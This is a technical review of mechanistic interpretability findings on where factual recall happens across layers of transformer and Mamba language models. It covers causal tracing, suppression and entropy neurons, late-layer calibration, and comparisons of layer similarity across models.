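In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) replaced the single layer with a range, identifying the MLPs in layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J's 28 layers as jointly responsible for recall. In their account, early attention gathers the subject's name at its last token before the MLPs act on it.

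Assembly and recall may overlap in GPT-2 XL. The peak at layer 15 comes after the eight layers the model needs to combine a word split into two pieces, but before the 18 it needs for four pieces. If names behave like split words, the model could still be combining the pieces of a long name in the same layers where it retrieves facts about a short one. Any boundary drawn between the two stages would then depend on which subjects the researchers chose.

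Geva and colleagues revised the original account, placing the enrichment of the subject in earlier layers and finding a more active role for attention. In GPT-2 XL, cancelling ten consecutive early MLPs at the last subject token cut the share of subject-related words among that token's top readings by about 88%, while cancelling attention over the same layers cut it by less than 30%.

Knockout then showed the order in which information reaches the answer position. Blocking the words that express the relation reduced the answer's probability by 35–45%, and blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced it by up to 60%. Blocking the relation did its damage at earlier layers, so the relation arrived before the subject, even when the prompt's word order changed.

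To find out whether attention merely copies the answer, they decoded each attention output at the answer position. The model's eventual answer was the top token in at least one attention output for 68.2% of the questions, and in at least one MLP output for 31.3%. Answers therefore emerge mainly through attention, but nearly a third of the questions had no such attention output, and their answers may form in another way.

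Some facts also appear to be stored in attention heads. In 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, a head's weights alone mapped a subject token to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, these heads were mostly between layers 24 and 45, well above the MLPs that earlier tracing had identified.

The layers that causal tracing identifies are not necessarily the best places to change a fact. Geva and colleagues cite work by Peter Hase and colleagues, who could change a model's answer by editing other layers. A strong tracing effect is therefore good evidence that a state carries something the answer needs, but weak evidence that the layer stores the fact.

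### Early attention in Qwen models

The enrich-then-extract account came from experiments on GPT-type models. Choe and colleagues extended the tests to Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, using 100 correctly answered facts per model. Their results support a larger role for early attention in Qwen-based models, but not their conclusion that early attention contributes more than the MLPs.

Restoring early attention outputs at the last subject token had a notably strong effect in Qwen2.5 1.5B and in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, a Qwen-based model distilled from DeepSeek's R1. However, Choe and colleagues describe attention and MLPs as contributing jointly in the wider Qwen family.

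Their *severing* test looks for necessity instead. They restore a clean state but hold one component at its corrupted output, then measure how much of the restoration effect disappears. For the layer where each component's effect was most concentrated, the losses were:

| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
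| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, the MLP matters about ten times as much as attention in Qwen, and attention matters less in Qwen than in GPT-2 XL. Choe and colleagues discount the result because information can bypass a severed attention layer through other routes. This explanation is plausible, but it implies only that no single attention layer is necessary, not that attention contributes more than the MLPs.

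They therefore added a stronger test, in which they set a component's output at the last subject token to zero over five consecutive layers and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens related to the subject. Zeroing early attention substantially lowered the count in Qwen, while zeroing early MLPs did so in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B. The count measures whether general information about the subject survives, not whether the model still gives the requested answer. If early attention mainly joined the pieces of a name, zeroing it would lower the count even if MLPs retrieved all the facts.

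Choe and colleagues tested that explanation on 100 prompts with single-token subjects. In the restoration test, early attention was still more important in the two Qwen-based models than in GPT-2 XL, so joining the pieces of a name cannot fully explain the difference. But attention can also act on a token's own vector, so early attention in Qwen may transform the name as early MLPs do in other models.

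The division between families has exceptions too. GPT-2 Large shows a strong early-attention effect in the restoration test, and Llama 3.2 3B shows one in the zeroing test. The distilled DeepSeek models generally resemble their Qwen or Llama base models, and the Llama-based version relies on MLPs. This suggests that the pattern comes from the base model's architecture or training and survives distillation. Choe and colleagues compared MLP size, number of heads, type of attention and vocabulary, but none of these explained the pattern.

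The families may use different components, but these are in early layers in all of them, so the dispute has limited relevance to relative depth. In both Qwen2.5 1.5B and the Qwen-based DeepSeek model of the same size, the attention effect was most concentrated in the fourth of 28 layers, and the important MLPs in GPT and Llama models are also early. The finding therefore does not directly explain the late appearance of answers in Qwen2.5 that Curth and colleagues found with the logit lens.

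### The same tests in Mamba

Mamba is a language model without attention or separate MLPs. Each of its layers combines a convolution, a gate and a *state-space module*, which carries forward a running summary of earlier tokens. If recall follows the same course in Mamba as in transformers, attention itself cannot be the cause.

Sen Sharma and colleagues traced 400 facts through Mamba 2.8B, which has 64 layers, and compared it with Pythia 2.8B. In both models, restoring a state had strong effects in early layers at the last subject token and in late layers at the answer position. The change between the two was abrupt in Mamba. Up to layer 46, a relative depth of 0.72, restoring the state at the answer position had almost no effect. After that layer, it recovered the answer completely.

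Mamba's components are less clearly specialized by position in the prompt than those of Pythia, a transformer. Pythia's MLPs matter at the subject but not at the end of the prompt, whereas no part of a Mamba layer has a strong effect only at the subject. The projection that writes each Mamba layer's output to the residual stream is the most important part at both positions.

Knockout was harder to transfer because Mamba mixes earlier tokens through a convolution and a nonlinear step, which kept the researchers from cutting the link between two particular tokens. They instead replaced what one token passes on with an average, which blocks its influence on every later token. Blocking the words that express the relation had the largest effect in the early and middle layers, where it reduced the answer's probability by up to 50%. Blocking the subject reduced the probability in the first layers,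 where Mamba assembles the name, and again around layers 43 to 48. The order matches the one in GPT-2 and GPT-J, but the method cannot show that the information goes directly to the answer position, because it also disturbs every token in between.

Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that predicting text from left to right is enough to produce this pattern. A model first has the whole name at the name's last token, so looking up facts about it isn't useful before then. The pattern appears in two very different architectures, which supports the idea, though the evidence comes from only one model of each kind.

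The answer appeared at a similar depth in a test of a later version of Mamba. Shinde (2026), in *Density Field State Space Models*, compressed the 48-layer Mamba-2 1.3B and gave it prompts such as "The capital of Germany is". He swapped the last token's state between prompts for two countries and recorded the layer at which the other country's capital became the more probable of the two. For all 45 pairs of ten countries, this happened at layers 32 to 36, or between 0.69 and 0.77 of depth counting completed layers.

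Shinde says the facts themselves are located in this window. The experiment swapped states only at the end of the prompt, so it shows when the country's identity or its capital has reached that position. The model may have retrieved the fact earlier, at the country's name. The model also gave the capitals probabilities of only 0.001 to 0.01, and neither the compressed model nor the original ranked a city first, so the swap changed which of two improbable answers was more probable.

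The two Mamba results still allow a rough comparison of depth scales. The change in Mamba 2.8B comes after layer 46, 18 layers before the end. In the 48-layer model, the same distance from the output would put the change after layer 30, which is too early, and the same distance from the input would put it after layer 46, which is far too late. The same fraction of total depth would put it at about layer 35, inside the observed window. But this agreement could be a coincidence, because the models differ in architecture, the prompts differ, and one model is heavily compressed.

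### Determined early, readable late

Putting the causal results side by side shows how far apart the events in one recall can be:

| Event | Model | Layers | Approximate relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word in two pieces is assembled | GPT-2 XL | 8 | 0.17 |
| Restoring the last subject token has its largest effect | GPT-2 XL | 15 | 0.31 |
| Most heads whose weights map subjects to answers | GPT-2 XL | 24–45 | 0.50–0.94 |
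| Restoring the answer position begins to restore the answer | Mamba 2.8B | After 46 | 0.72 |

In GPT-2 XL, restoring the state at "Needle" after layer 15 can bring "Seattle" back, even though most of the heads that extract answers come later. The remaining 33 layers can still use the restored state to retrieve more facts about the landmark, select its location and move that fact to "downtown". A readout at "downtown" after layer 15 would recover nothing about Seattle, because the information has not yet reached that position.

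The state at "Needle" need not contain "Seattle" either. It may only identify the landmark. For example, if the subject is a single token, such as "France", restoring its clean embedding before the first layer undoes the corruption entirely. The indirect effect is then as large as it can be, although no layer has retrieved anything by that point. A state can therefore determine the answer, given the rest of the prompt and the later layers, without containing it.

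The same reasoning explains why the effect peaks in the middle of the network for a name in several pieces. Restoring "Needle" at the input has little effect while "Space" is still noisy, because the name remains incomplete. Several layers later, the clean state at "Needle" contains information from both pieces, so restoring it repairs the whole name. Near the end of the network, restoring it is too late, because attention at "downtown" has already copied the relevant information from the noisy version. The peak falls after the model has assembled the name and before it has finished extracting the answer. It would move later if assembly took longer and earlier if extraction began sooner, even if the answer became readable at the same layer.

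Patching at the answer position comes closer to measuring when an answer arrives, but a readout can still give an earlier or later depth. In Mamba 2.8B, the state after layer 46 is enough to produce the right answer, but it might encode that answer in a form that the output layer can decode only after further layers. The logit lens would then give a later depth than patching. A fitted lens might instead rank the right answer first at layer 30, where swapping the state has almost no effect on the output. That reading would be either a guess produced by the lens or a trace of information that the model does not use. Running both tests on the same prompts would show whether the answer arrives late or is present earlier but not yet decodable, and would also identify readings too early to be the source of the model's answer.

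## Neurons and heads in the last layers: sharper or less certain answers

When the logit lens first ranks "Paris" highest, the model usually still has layers to run. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* originally proposed that the last of these layers sharpen the prediction by removing weaker candidates, which would leave more probability for the best one. Other researchers have found that in factual recall, the right answer often loses probability just before the output. This affects depth measurements because if the last layer lowers the answer's probability, that probability peaks before the output, and a threshold set as a share of its final value becomes easier to pass.

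### Neurons that raise or lower particular words

An MLP first computes several thousand intermediate numbers from the state it receives. Each number is the activation of one *neuron*, and each neuron has a fixed vector of output weights. A neuron with activation $n$ and output weights $w$ adds $n w$ to the residual stream. Leaving out the final normalisation and anything later layers do, one unit of activation changes the vocabulary scores by

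$$e = W_U w$$

which is a list with one number for each token. Lad and colleagues sorted neurons by the shape of this list, using a procedure that Wes Gurnee and others had developed on GPT-2. With $\mu$ for the mean of the list and $\sigma$ for its standard deviation, they used two statistics:

$$\text{skew} = \mathrm{mean}\left[\left(\frac{e-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3\right] \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \mathrm{mean}\left[\left(\frac{e-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right]$$

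Kurtosis is high when a few tokens are affected far more than the rest. Skew gives the direction of those large effects. A *prediction neuron* has high kurtosis and positive skew, so it raises the scores of a few tokens. A *suppression neuron* has high kurtosis and negative skew, so it lowers them. Three invented neurons in a model with 50,000 tokens show the difference:

| Effect on the scores | Kurtosis | Skew | Type |
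|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for 50 words ending in "-ing", 0 for the rest | 998 | 31.6 | Prediction |
| −1 for the same 50 words, 0 for the rest | 998 | −31.6 | Suppression |
| +1 for half the tokens, −1 for the other half | 1 | 0 | Neither |

In GPT-2, Pythia and Phi, prediction neurons become common near the midpoint and peak at about 85% of depth. Their number then falls, and suppression neurons outnumber them in the last few layers. In the best Phi models, prediction neurons reach about 15% of the neurons in a layer and suppression neurons about 25%, several times the density in GPT-2 and Pythia. The number of layers cannot explain the higher density, since the Phi models have 24 or 32 layers, the same as the Pythia models in the comparison. Differences in training data might explain it, but the study did not vary training data separately.

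The count of prediction neurons depends on the same matrix as the logit lens, so it would exclude a neuron that promotes "Paris" in coordinates that later layers translate into output coordinates. The rise in prediction neurons at the midpoint therefore does not independently confirm that the lens's predictions begin to improve there. Both could mark the depth at which the model starts to write in output coordinates.

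The test also assumes that activations are positive. This is nearly true in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi, whose activation function never goes far below zero. In Llama and Qwen, each activation is the product of two numbers and can be strongly negative. When it is, a neuron with positive skew lowers the scores of its tokens. The 2025 revision extends the count to Qwen2.5, where output weights alone cannot reliably separate the two types.

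The number of suppression neurons, even if counted correctly, would not show whether the last layers sharpen the output, because the effect depends on which token's score they lower. Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 0.7 and "Lyon" 0.3, which gives an entropy of 0.88 bits. Lowering the score of "Lyon" by 1 reduces the entropy to 0.57 bits, while lowering the score of "Paris" by 1 increases it to just under 1 bit.

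Suppression alone can also produce an onset. If "not" scores 6 and "Paris" scores 5, a neuron that lowers the score of "not" by 2 puts "Paris" first without raising the score of "Paris". Some late onsets under a top-1 criterion may therefore reflect a drop in a competitor's score rather than a rise in the answer's.

### Running late layers twice

To test sharpening more directly, the 2025 revision ran each layer in a block of five consecutive layers twice, in the order 5-5-6-6-7-7 and so on, and measured the output's entropy. Repeating a block in the second half of a model consistently lowered the entropy relative to the unmodified model. Repeating earlier blocks lowered it less.

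In the notation used earlier for swaps and deletions, running layer $l$ twice gives approximately

$$h + 2f_l + J_l f_l$$

so the layer's contribution roughly doubles. The result is good evidence that writing more of what late layers write makes the model more confident. But it is a net effect of five layers, which is 42% of the smallest GPT-2 and 10% of the largest. One layer in the block could spread the probability out while the other four concentrate it.

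Lad and colleagues also found better benchmark scores when they repeated layers at 80–90% of depth, for example with Qwen on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage. They attribute the gain to clearer predictions. Sharpening probably doesn't fully explain the gain, because multiplying every score by the same factor would sharpen a distribution without changing its top token. The second pass may also have changed which candidates were ahead.

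### Capitals that lose probability in the last layer

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) present evidence for the opposite effect in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*. They tested three sizes of GPT-2, OPT-1.3B, and the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 225 prompts, such as "As we all know, the capital of France is", made by combining fifteen countries with fifteen templates. In a second task, the models had to name the company that developed a product.

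Under the logit lens, the country's name becomes prominent at the answer position before the capital overtakes it. In GPT-2 small, both lose much of their probability in the last two layers. Lv and colleagues call the final layer's effect on the right answer an "anti-overconfidence" mechanism and trace it to two causes.

One cause of the less certain answers is attention. Most heads in the last layer of GPT-2 small attend to the first token of the prompt, which earlier work treats as a sign that a head is inactive. These heads still write to the answer position, and the output of several decodes to common tokens such as "and" or "a". The other cause is the MLP. Lv and colleagues used regression to express its output as a weighted sum of the incoming state and the attention outputs, plus a constant vector. In GPT-2 medium and large, that vector points away from the capital and towards the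 average token, weighted by frequency.

Reversing the two effects in GPT-2 small raised the final probability of the right capital almost fivefold:

| Change to the last layer | Probability of the right capital |
|---|---|
| None | 5.53% |
| Heads can attend only to the answer position | 15.51% |
| The MLP's constant vector is also subtracted | 25.93% |

These results show that the last layer lowers the probability of correct capitals, but not that it does so in response to overconfidence. The constant is the same for every prompt in the task, so the model adds it whether it is confident or not. A mechanism against overconfidence should also help when the model is wrong, but the experiment tracked only the right answer. Testing this would require prompts on which the model confidently names the wrong city.

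The claim that the mechanism is universal is also too strong. Lv and colleagues could test the pull towards the average token only in GPT-2, because they lacked the training text of the other models. They describe that part of their work as anecdotal. In both versions of Llama 2, the last layer's attention heads raise the probability of the right answer, and only the MLP lowers it.

Some late components instead lower the scores of the answer's competitors. In GPT-2 small, two heads in the last two layers mainly lower the score of the country's name, which the model might otherwise repeat. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) found a similar effect in two models on questions with several right answers. The models first promoted all the answers, then attention in the final layers lowered the scores of those already given, and MLPs strengthened this effect. If a prompt asks for French cities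 and already lists Paris, a readout shortly before the end of the model could therefore find "Paris" even though later layers suppress it.

Curth and colleagues found a similar dip outside factual recall, in the total probability of relation words. The entropy of the lens's distribution falls once those words become decodable, then rises again at the end. They suggest that the last layers may be improving calibration, and cite the result on capitals as a similar effect.

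### Confidence without a change of answer

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explained in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* how *entropy neurons* can lower a model's confidence without favouring any token. These neurons have large output weights, but the weights point in directions that the unembedding maps almost to zero. GPT-2 small has about a dozen such directions out of 768.

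The neuron works through the division in the final normalisation. In the earlier example with two coordinates, the unembedding row for "Paris" is $(1, 0)$ and the row for "Lyon" is $(-1, 0)$. If the last state is $(3, 0)$, dividing by its root mean square, 2.12, gives scores of 1.41 and −1.41, so "Paris" has a probability of 94%. Suppose an entropy neuron then adds 4 to the second coordinate. Both rows are zero in that coordinate, but the root mean square rises to 3.54. The scores shrink to 0.85 and −0.85, and the probability of "Paris" drops to 85%, though it still ranks first.

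To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss. They then repeated the test with the normalisation's divisor held fixed. Fixing the divisor removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. This makes it one of the better replicated findings about the last layer, although the effects vary between models.

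Through this mechanism, a large MLP output can shrink all the scores at once, which would make the prediction less certain. This complicates the interpretation by Lad and colleagues, who took the growth of MLP outputs near the end of the model as a sign of a larger contribution to the prediction.

Stolfo and colleagues also tested what the neurons do when the model is wrong, which the work on capitals did not. In GPT-2 small, one entropy neuron slightly increased the loss on tokens that the model predicted correctly, but prevented very large losses when the model was confident and wrong. Training favors this because lower confidence can reduce the average loss. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and its first choice is right 80% of the time. If it always gives that choice a probability of 0.99, its average loss is 1.34 bits. At 0.80, the average loss is 0.72 bits, the lowest it can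 reach.

The same neuron is also active when text repeats. The researchers gave GPT-2 small a sequence of 100 tokens followed by the same 100 again, which makes the second half easy to predict. When they stopped the neuron's activation from rising above its average in the first half, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%, which shows that the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence.

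A second type, *token frequency neurons*, moves the output towards or away from the token frequencies in the training text. One of these neurons in Pythia 410M lowers the scores of common tokens. This brings the output closer to those frequencies because the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than they occur. GPT-2's last MLP appears to reduce confidence by pushing the output towards common tokens, so the two families may reach a similar result through opposite changes to the scores.

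### Whether the findings conflict

Part of the disagreement is about which layers to compare. If a lens distribution has an entropy of 10 bits at the midpoint, 2 bits at a relative depth of 0.9 and 2.5 bits at the output, the second half of the network has sharpened the prediction overall, but the last tenth has made it less certain. The repetition experiment covers blocks of several layers, while the strongest evidence of suppression comes from the final layer alone.

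Prompts also differ, since ordinary text has many acceptable continuations, while the researchers accept only one answer to each factual prompt, although the model may assign probability to others. After "The capital of France is", GPT-2 small often predicts "not", which is grammatical but names no city. When the prompt read "France's capital is", "located" was the top prediction at layer 10 of 12 for almost every country. Putting one or two completed examples before the question reduced the final drop and made the country and the capital visible one layer earlier. In a 12-layer model, changing only the prompt therefore shifted the depth by about 8 percentage points.

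An answer can therefore become less probable in the whole vocabulary while becoming more dominant among the possible answers. An invented example shows how:

| | Before the last layer | At the output |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Other cities | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| "not", "located" and other words | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Share of "Paris" among cities | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The last layer has made the model less likely to name any city, but more certain which one it would name. A fall in the total probability of an answer set could reflect either this or real doubt about the answer. In the family stories, "Elizabeth is Michael's" could continue with "younger" or "only" before the relation word. Dividing the probability of the right relation by the total for all 14 relations would show whether the last layers also make the models less certain of the relation.

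In Llama 2 7B, chat training changed the confidence of the answer far more than the depth at which it appeared. The base version gave the right capital a probability of 29%, and the chat version gave it 77%. Lv and colleagues suggest that instruction training may weaken the final suppression, since people prefer a city to an evasive continuation, but they did not test this. In both versions, the country's name reached the answer position at layer 20 of 32, and layers 20 and 23 turned it into the capital.

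Omitting the chat format may also lower a chat model's confidence in the last layers, as Curth and colleagues suspected with Phi-4-Reasoning. Results from the two kinds of model should therefore be averaged together only if they used the same prompt format.

The confidence a model expresses in words is a separate matter. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found that, in instruction-trained models, the components behind inflated verbal confidence responded to the chosen answer largely regardless of whether it was correct. It cites earlier work in which aligned models were often more overconfident than their pretrained counterparts. Post-training is therefore a plausible source of excess confidence, but these findings do not show that it disables the last layer's effect on token probabilities.

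When measuring depth, choosing between rank and probability matters more than choosing between the two accounts. Jack Merullo and colleagues described a last phase of recall in which the answer stays top-ranked until the output, but Lv and colleagues point out that rank does not show the fall in the answer's probability. Entropy neurons would barely affect the layer at which the answer first ranks top, because they leave the order of tokens almost unchanged. They could change the layer at which the answer's probability peaks, and they would affect the KL divergence from the output at every earlier layer.

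The suppression that Lv and colleagues describe occurs in the last layer of GPT-2 small, medium and large, while the relative depth of recall varies. The capital overtakes the country after 11 of 12 layers in GPT-2 small, 16 of 24 in GPT-2 medium and 23 of 36 in GPT-2 large, or at relative depths of 0.92, 0.67 and 0.64. The last layer makes up 8% of the smallest network and 3% of the largest. In GPT-2 small, suppression therefore occurs in the layer right after recall.

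But researchers have also studied the final layer most closely. Stolfo and colleagues restricted their study to it because its neurons affect the output directly. *Calibration Across Layers* (2025) tested several open models on MMLU and found a broader "confidence correction phase" in the upper layers, after the models had settled on an answer. It also found that adjusting a small set of directions in the residual stream could improve calibration without reducing accuracy. If confidence is adjusted over several layers, the number of layers involved might scale with the model's depth after all.

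### From sharpening to calibration

The NeurIPS abstract, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, renames the last stage "residual calibration" without giving a reason. The 2024 abstract described the last layer as sharpening the distribution, but the new one describes it as suppressing irrelevant features "to finalize the output distribution". This description no longer requires entropy to fall, so it is compatible with the rise in entropy at the end of some Pythia models, the dip in relation words and the loss of probability for capitals.

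Allowing the final stage to either raise or lower entropy makes the claim harder to refute, because neither change can then count against it. The claim that the stage sharpens answers predicts that entropy will fall between the start of the stage and the output, so a rise would count against it.

"Calibration" also has a stricter meaning that would make the claim testable again. A model is calibrated in this sense if the answers it gives a probability of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. For those answers, the last layers would have to lower an earlier probability of 0.95 but raise one of 0.6. The neuron counts, MLP sizes and entropy curves that Lad and colleagues use to support the stage do not compare confidence with accuracy, so they cannot show this kind of calibration. One could test for it by grouping the lens's predictions by probability at each late layer and checking whether the share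 of correct answers in each group gets closer to that probability towards the output.

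## Comparing whole layers between models

Two models could have similar internal states at matching depths whether or not they are answering factual questions. To test this, researchers run both models on the same texts and check whether texts with similar representations in a layer of one model also have similar representations in a layer of the other. This method needs no questions, answer lists or accuracy thresholds, so it avoids many of the choices that make onset depths hard to compare.

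### Measuring similarity without shared coordinates

A researcher cannot directly compare a vector from Llama with one from Gemma, because the two can have different numbers of dimensions and their coordinates have no common meaning. The usual solution is to run the same texts through both models and compare how the texts' vectors relate to each other in one model with how they relate in the other.

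*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) uses all the texts at once. Let $X$ be a table of states from a layer of one model, with a row for each text and a column for each coordinate, and let $Y$ be the same for a layer of the other model. After subtracting each column's mean, Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compute

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

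where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. An invented example with four prompts shows what it leaves out:

| Prompt | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| France's capital | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) | (3, 0) |
| Italy's capital | (3, −1) | (1, 3) | (3, 0) |
| France's currency | (−3, 1) | (−1, −3) | (−3, 0) |
| Italy's currency | (−3, −1) | (1, −3) | (−3, 0) |

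If the states in layer B are those in layer A rotated by 90 degrees, the CKA between the two layers is 1. This is desirable because independently trained models need not use the same axes. CKA is also unaffected by overall scale.

Layer C has a CKA of 0.99 with layer A, even though it does not encode the country. In layer A, the coordinate that separates capitals from currencies has nine times the variance of the one that separates France from Italy, so it dominates the score. A probe could tell the countries apart in layer A but not in layer C. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) points out that CKA does not identify which features two models share.

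*Nearest-neighbour overlap* measures how far the same texts are close together in two layers. For each text, one lists the $k$ texts with the most similar states in each layer and calculates the share that the two lists have in common. The score is the average share over all texts. It does not depend on how far away the neighbours are or how the more distant texts are arranged. In the example, with $k = 1$, every prompt's nearest neighbour in both A and C is the other prompt with the same question, so the overlap is 1 and again does not show that the country is absent.

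The two measures have very different chance levels. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the CKA of unrelated states grows with width relative to the number of texts. If both sets of states are random noise of width $d$, a short calculation puts the expected CKA on $n$ texts at about $d/(n+d)$, which is 0.67 for a width of 4,096 and 2,048 texts. Real states vary mostly in a few directions, which lowers the figure, but wider models can still look more alike just because they are wider. The chance level for neighbour overlap is $k/(n-1)$ at any width, where $k$ is the number of neighbours. With ten neighbours and the same 2,048 texts, that is 0.005.

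Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling the texts in one model to measure the chance level directly. They also warn against reporting only the best-matching pair of layers. Two 80-layer models have 6,400 possible pairs and two 16-layer models have only 256, so the deeper models are more likely to produce a high score by chance.

### Mapping a 28-layer Qwen onto a 48-layer one

Csordás and colleagues used a more direct test on two models from one family, Qwen2.5 1.5B, with 28 layers, and Qwen2.5 14B, with 48. They trained a separate linear map from every layer of the smaller model to every layer of the larger one, 1,344 maps in all. For the map $f_{lm}$ from layer $m$ of the small model to layer $l$ of the large one, they measured the relative error

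$$\frac{\lVert h_l^{\text{14B}} - f_{lm}(h_m^{\text{1.5B}}) \rVert}{\lVert h_l^{\text{14B}} \rVert}$$

The two models had to share a tokenizer so that their states referred to the same tokens. They also had to be trained independently, because a model distilled from another might copy its layers.

The errors were lowest along the diagonal, where the two layers have the same relative depth. Layer 14 is halfway through the smaller model. The matching layer in the larger model would be layer 24 if layers correspond by relative depth, layer 14 if they correspond by distance from the input, and layer 34 if they correspond by distance from the output. These candidates are ten layers apart, so the difference should be visible even on a heatmap, which is how Csordás and colleagues present the result. They do not summarize it as a slope or give an interval, and they note that some ranges of layers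 were easier to predict than others.

They conclude that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers rather than using them for new kinds of computation. The first claim is better supported than the second. The error is measured on the whole state, so a new result that took up a small part of the deeper model's state would barely change the error.

Two less detailed comparisons agree with the diagonal. *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (2025) compared Llama 2 chat models of different sizes on programming problems and found that CKA was highest between roughly corresponding layers, from shallow to deep. On the project page *Evolution of LLM Stages*, Gandikota, Loftus and colleagues compared Llama models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters by correlating their tables of dissimilarities between texts. They found similar representations at similar relative depths. Within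 a family, matching layers by fractional depth is therefore a reasonable first guess for the network as a whole.

### Shared neighbours in 24 models

The broadest comparison between families is *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, by Christopher Wolfram and Aaron Schein. They tested 24 open models from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute (the maker of Falcon). The models, which include one Mamba model, have 1 to 70 billion parameters and 16 to 80 layers. They ran each model on 2,048 web texts and took the state at the last token. They then measured how much each text's ten nearest neighbours overlapped for every pair of layers across every pair of models.

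For one text, an announcement about an ice-climbing series, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B shared seven of ten neighbours. Many of these neighbours ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, so the layers may have been responding to that. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six of ten, but the neighbours in Llama's layer 30 were completely different from those in its layer 10. The models therefore share a sequence of arrangements, which is more informative than sharing a single obvious one.

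In all 276 pairs of models, layers at similar relative depths were more alike on average than layers at different depths. Neighbouring layers are not independent, so Wolfram and Schein compared each result with scrambled versions of it that kept local patterns intact. The largest p-value was 0.005, or 0.015 when they scrambled in larger blocks.

This test is strong evidence that the order of layers corresponds between families, but not evidence for a fractional scale. For each layer of the shallower model, the "diagonal" is a band in the deeper model that runs from the layer with the same number to the layer at the same distance from the output, so all three rival depth scales fall inside it. The band covers 11 of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers in the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, and 49 of Llama 3.1 70B's 80 layers in the comparison with Mistral 7B. Even the first example, layers 10 and 20, pairs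 a relative depth of 0.31 with one of 0.48.

The case for proportionality rests on a separate plot of each layer's best match, which Wolfram and Schein describe as never far from proportional. They also describe an exception, in which the early layers of Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B match almost one to one, while Llama's middle layers correspond to far fewer layers in Mistral. They suggest that the first 15 to 20 layers generally correspond by number, perhaps because every model has to parse its input. If so, layer 16 of each model would match, even though it is halfway through Mistral and only a fifth of the way through Llama. This would fit the fixed number of layers that Pythia models need to assemble a word, though that number is only four to seven.

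### Whether effective depth grows with size

In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found a sharp change near the middle. Layers in the first half write content that later tokens use, while most layers in the second half only refine the current prediction. A model's *effective depth* is the depth at which this change occurs.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, measured it in Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used three criteria. The first is the point where a layer's output, on average, stops opposing the existing residual stream and starts reinforcing it, so that their cosine similarity changes from negative to positive. The other two use the logit lens: the point where its KL divergence from the final output falls below half its maximum, and the point where its top five tokens first overlap with the final top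 five by more than 0.3. The results for the instruction-trained models on HellaSwag, with the number of layers left in brackets, are:

| Model | Layers | Cosine changes sign | KL divergence halves | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.61 (11) | 0.79 (6) | 0.86 (4) |
| 7B | 28 | 0.64 (10) | 0.93 (2) | 0.96 (1) |
| 14B | 48 | 0.58 (20) | 0.85 (7) | 0.96 (2) |
| 32B | 64 | 0.69 (20) | 0.95 (3) | 0.97 (2) |

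Hu and colleagues conclude that the effective share of depth stays about the same as models grow. The cosine results support this conclusion, since the number of layers left roughly doubles between the 28-layer models and the two deeper ones, while the fraction stays between 0.58 and 0.69. The two lens criteria are less useful for testing this because the switch comes so close to the output that a fixed distance of a few layers fits about as well as a fixed fraction.

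The first two models have the same number of layers, but the point where the divergence halves differs by 14 percentage points of depth. Something other than layer count, such as width, must be responsible. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that relative depth rises mildly with model size under the lens criteria, which they describe as somewhat unstable. For one distilled 1.5B model, the halving criterion gave a relative depth of 0.07 on school mathematics and 0.75 on HellaSwag.

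They also found no consistent increase in effective depth for harder tasks or for models trained to reason at length. By contrast, Curth and colleagues found that some larger models settle on answers to harder family stories several layers later. The two results are compatible if a model begins refining its predictions at a fixed depth but needs more layers to reach the right answer on harder questions.

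### Two peaks in 80-layer models

A stretched copy of a small model should have one peak for each peak in the small model. A forum post reports an exception in two 80-layer models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B.

The author gave models very short texts and trained probes on the last token's activations at each layer. In the simplest test, the text was a phrase such as "An apple", and the probe had to classify whether the object had a property such as being edible. Other tests concerned relations between two items, such as whether an object is likely to be found in a scene or whether an animal would eat a certain food. The food probe was trained on herbivores and tested on carnivores, or the reverse, so it could not succeed by memorising animals. A final test used fifty analogies such as "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken". Invalid versions swapped the last two nouns, so the probe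 had to use all four.

In Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, single objects were easiest to classify in layers 2–7, two-item relations in layers 8–12, and analogies in layers 10–15. In the 80-layer Llama, classification of both relations and analogies peaked in layers 12–16, dipped, and peaked again in layers 25–33.

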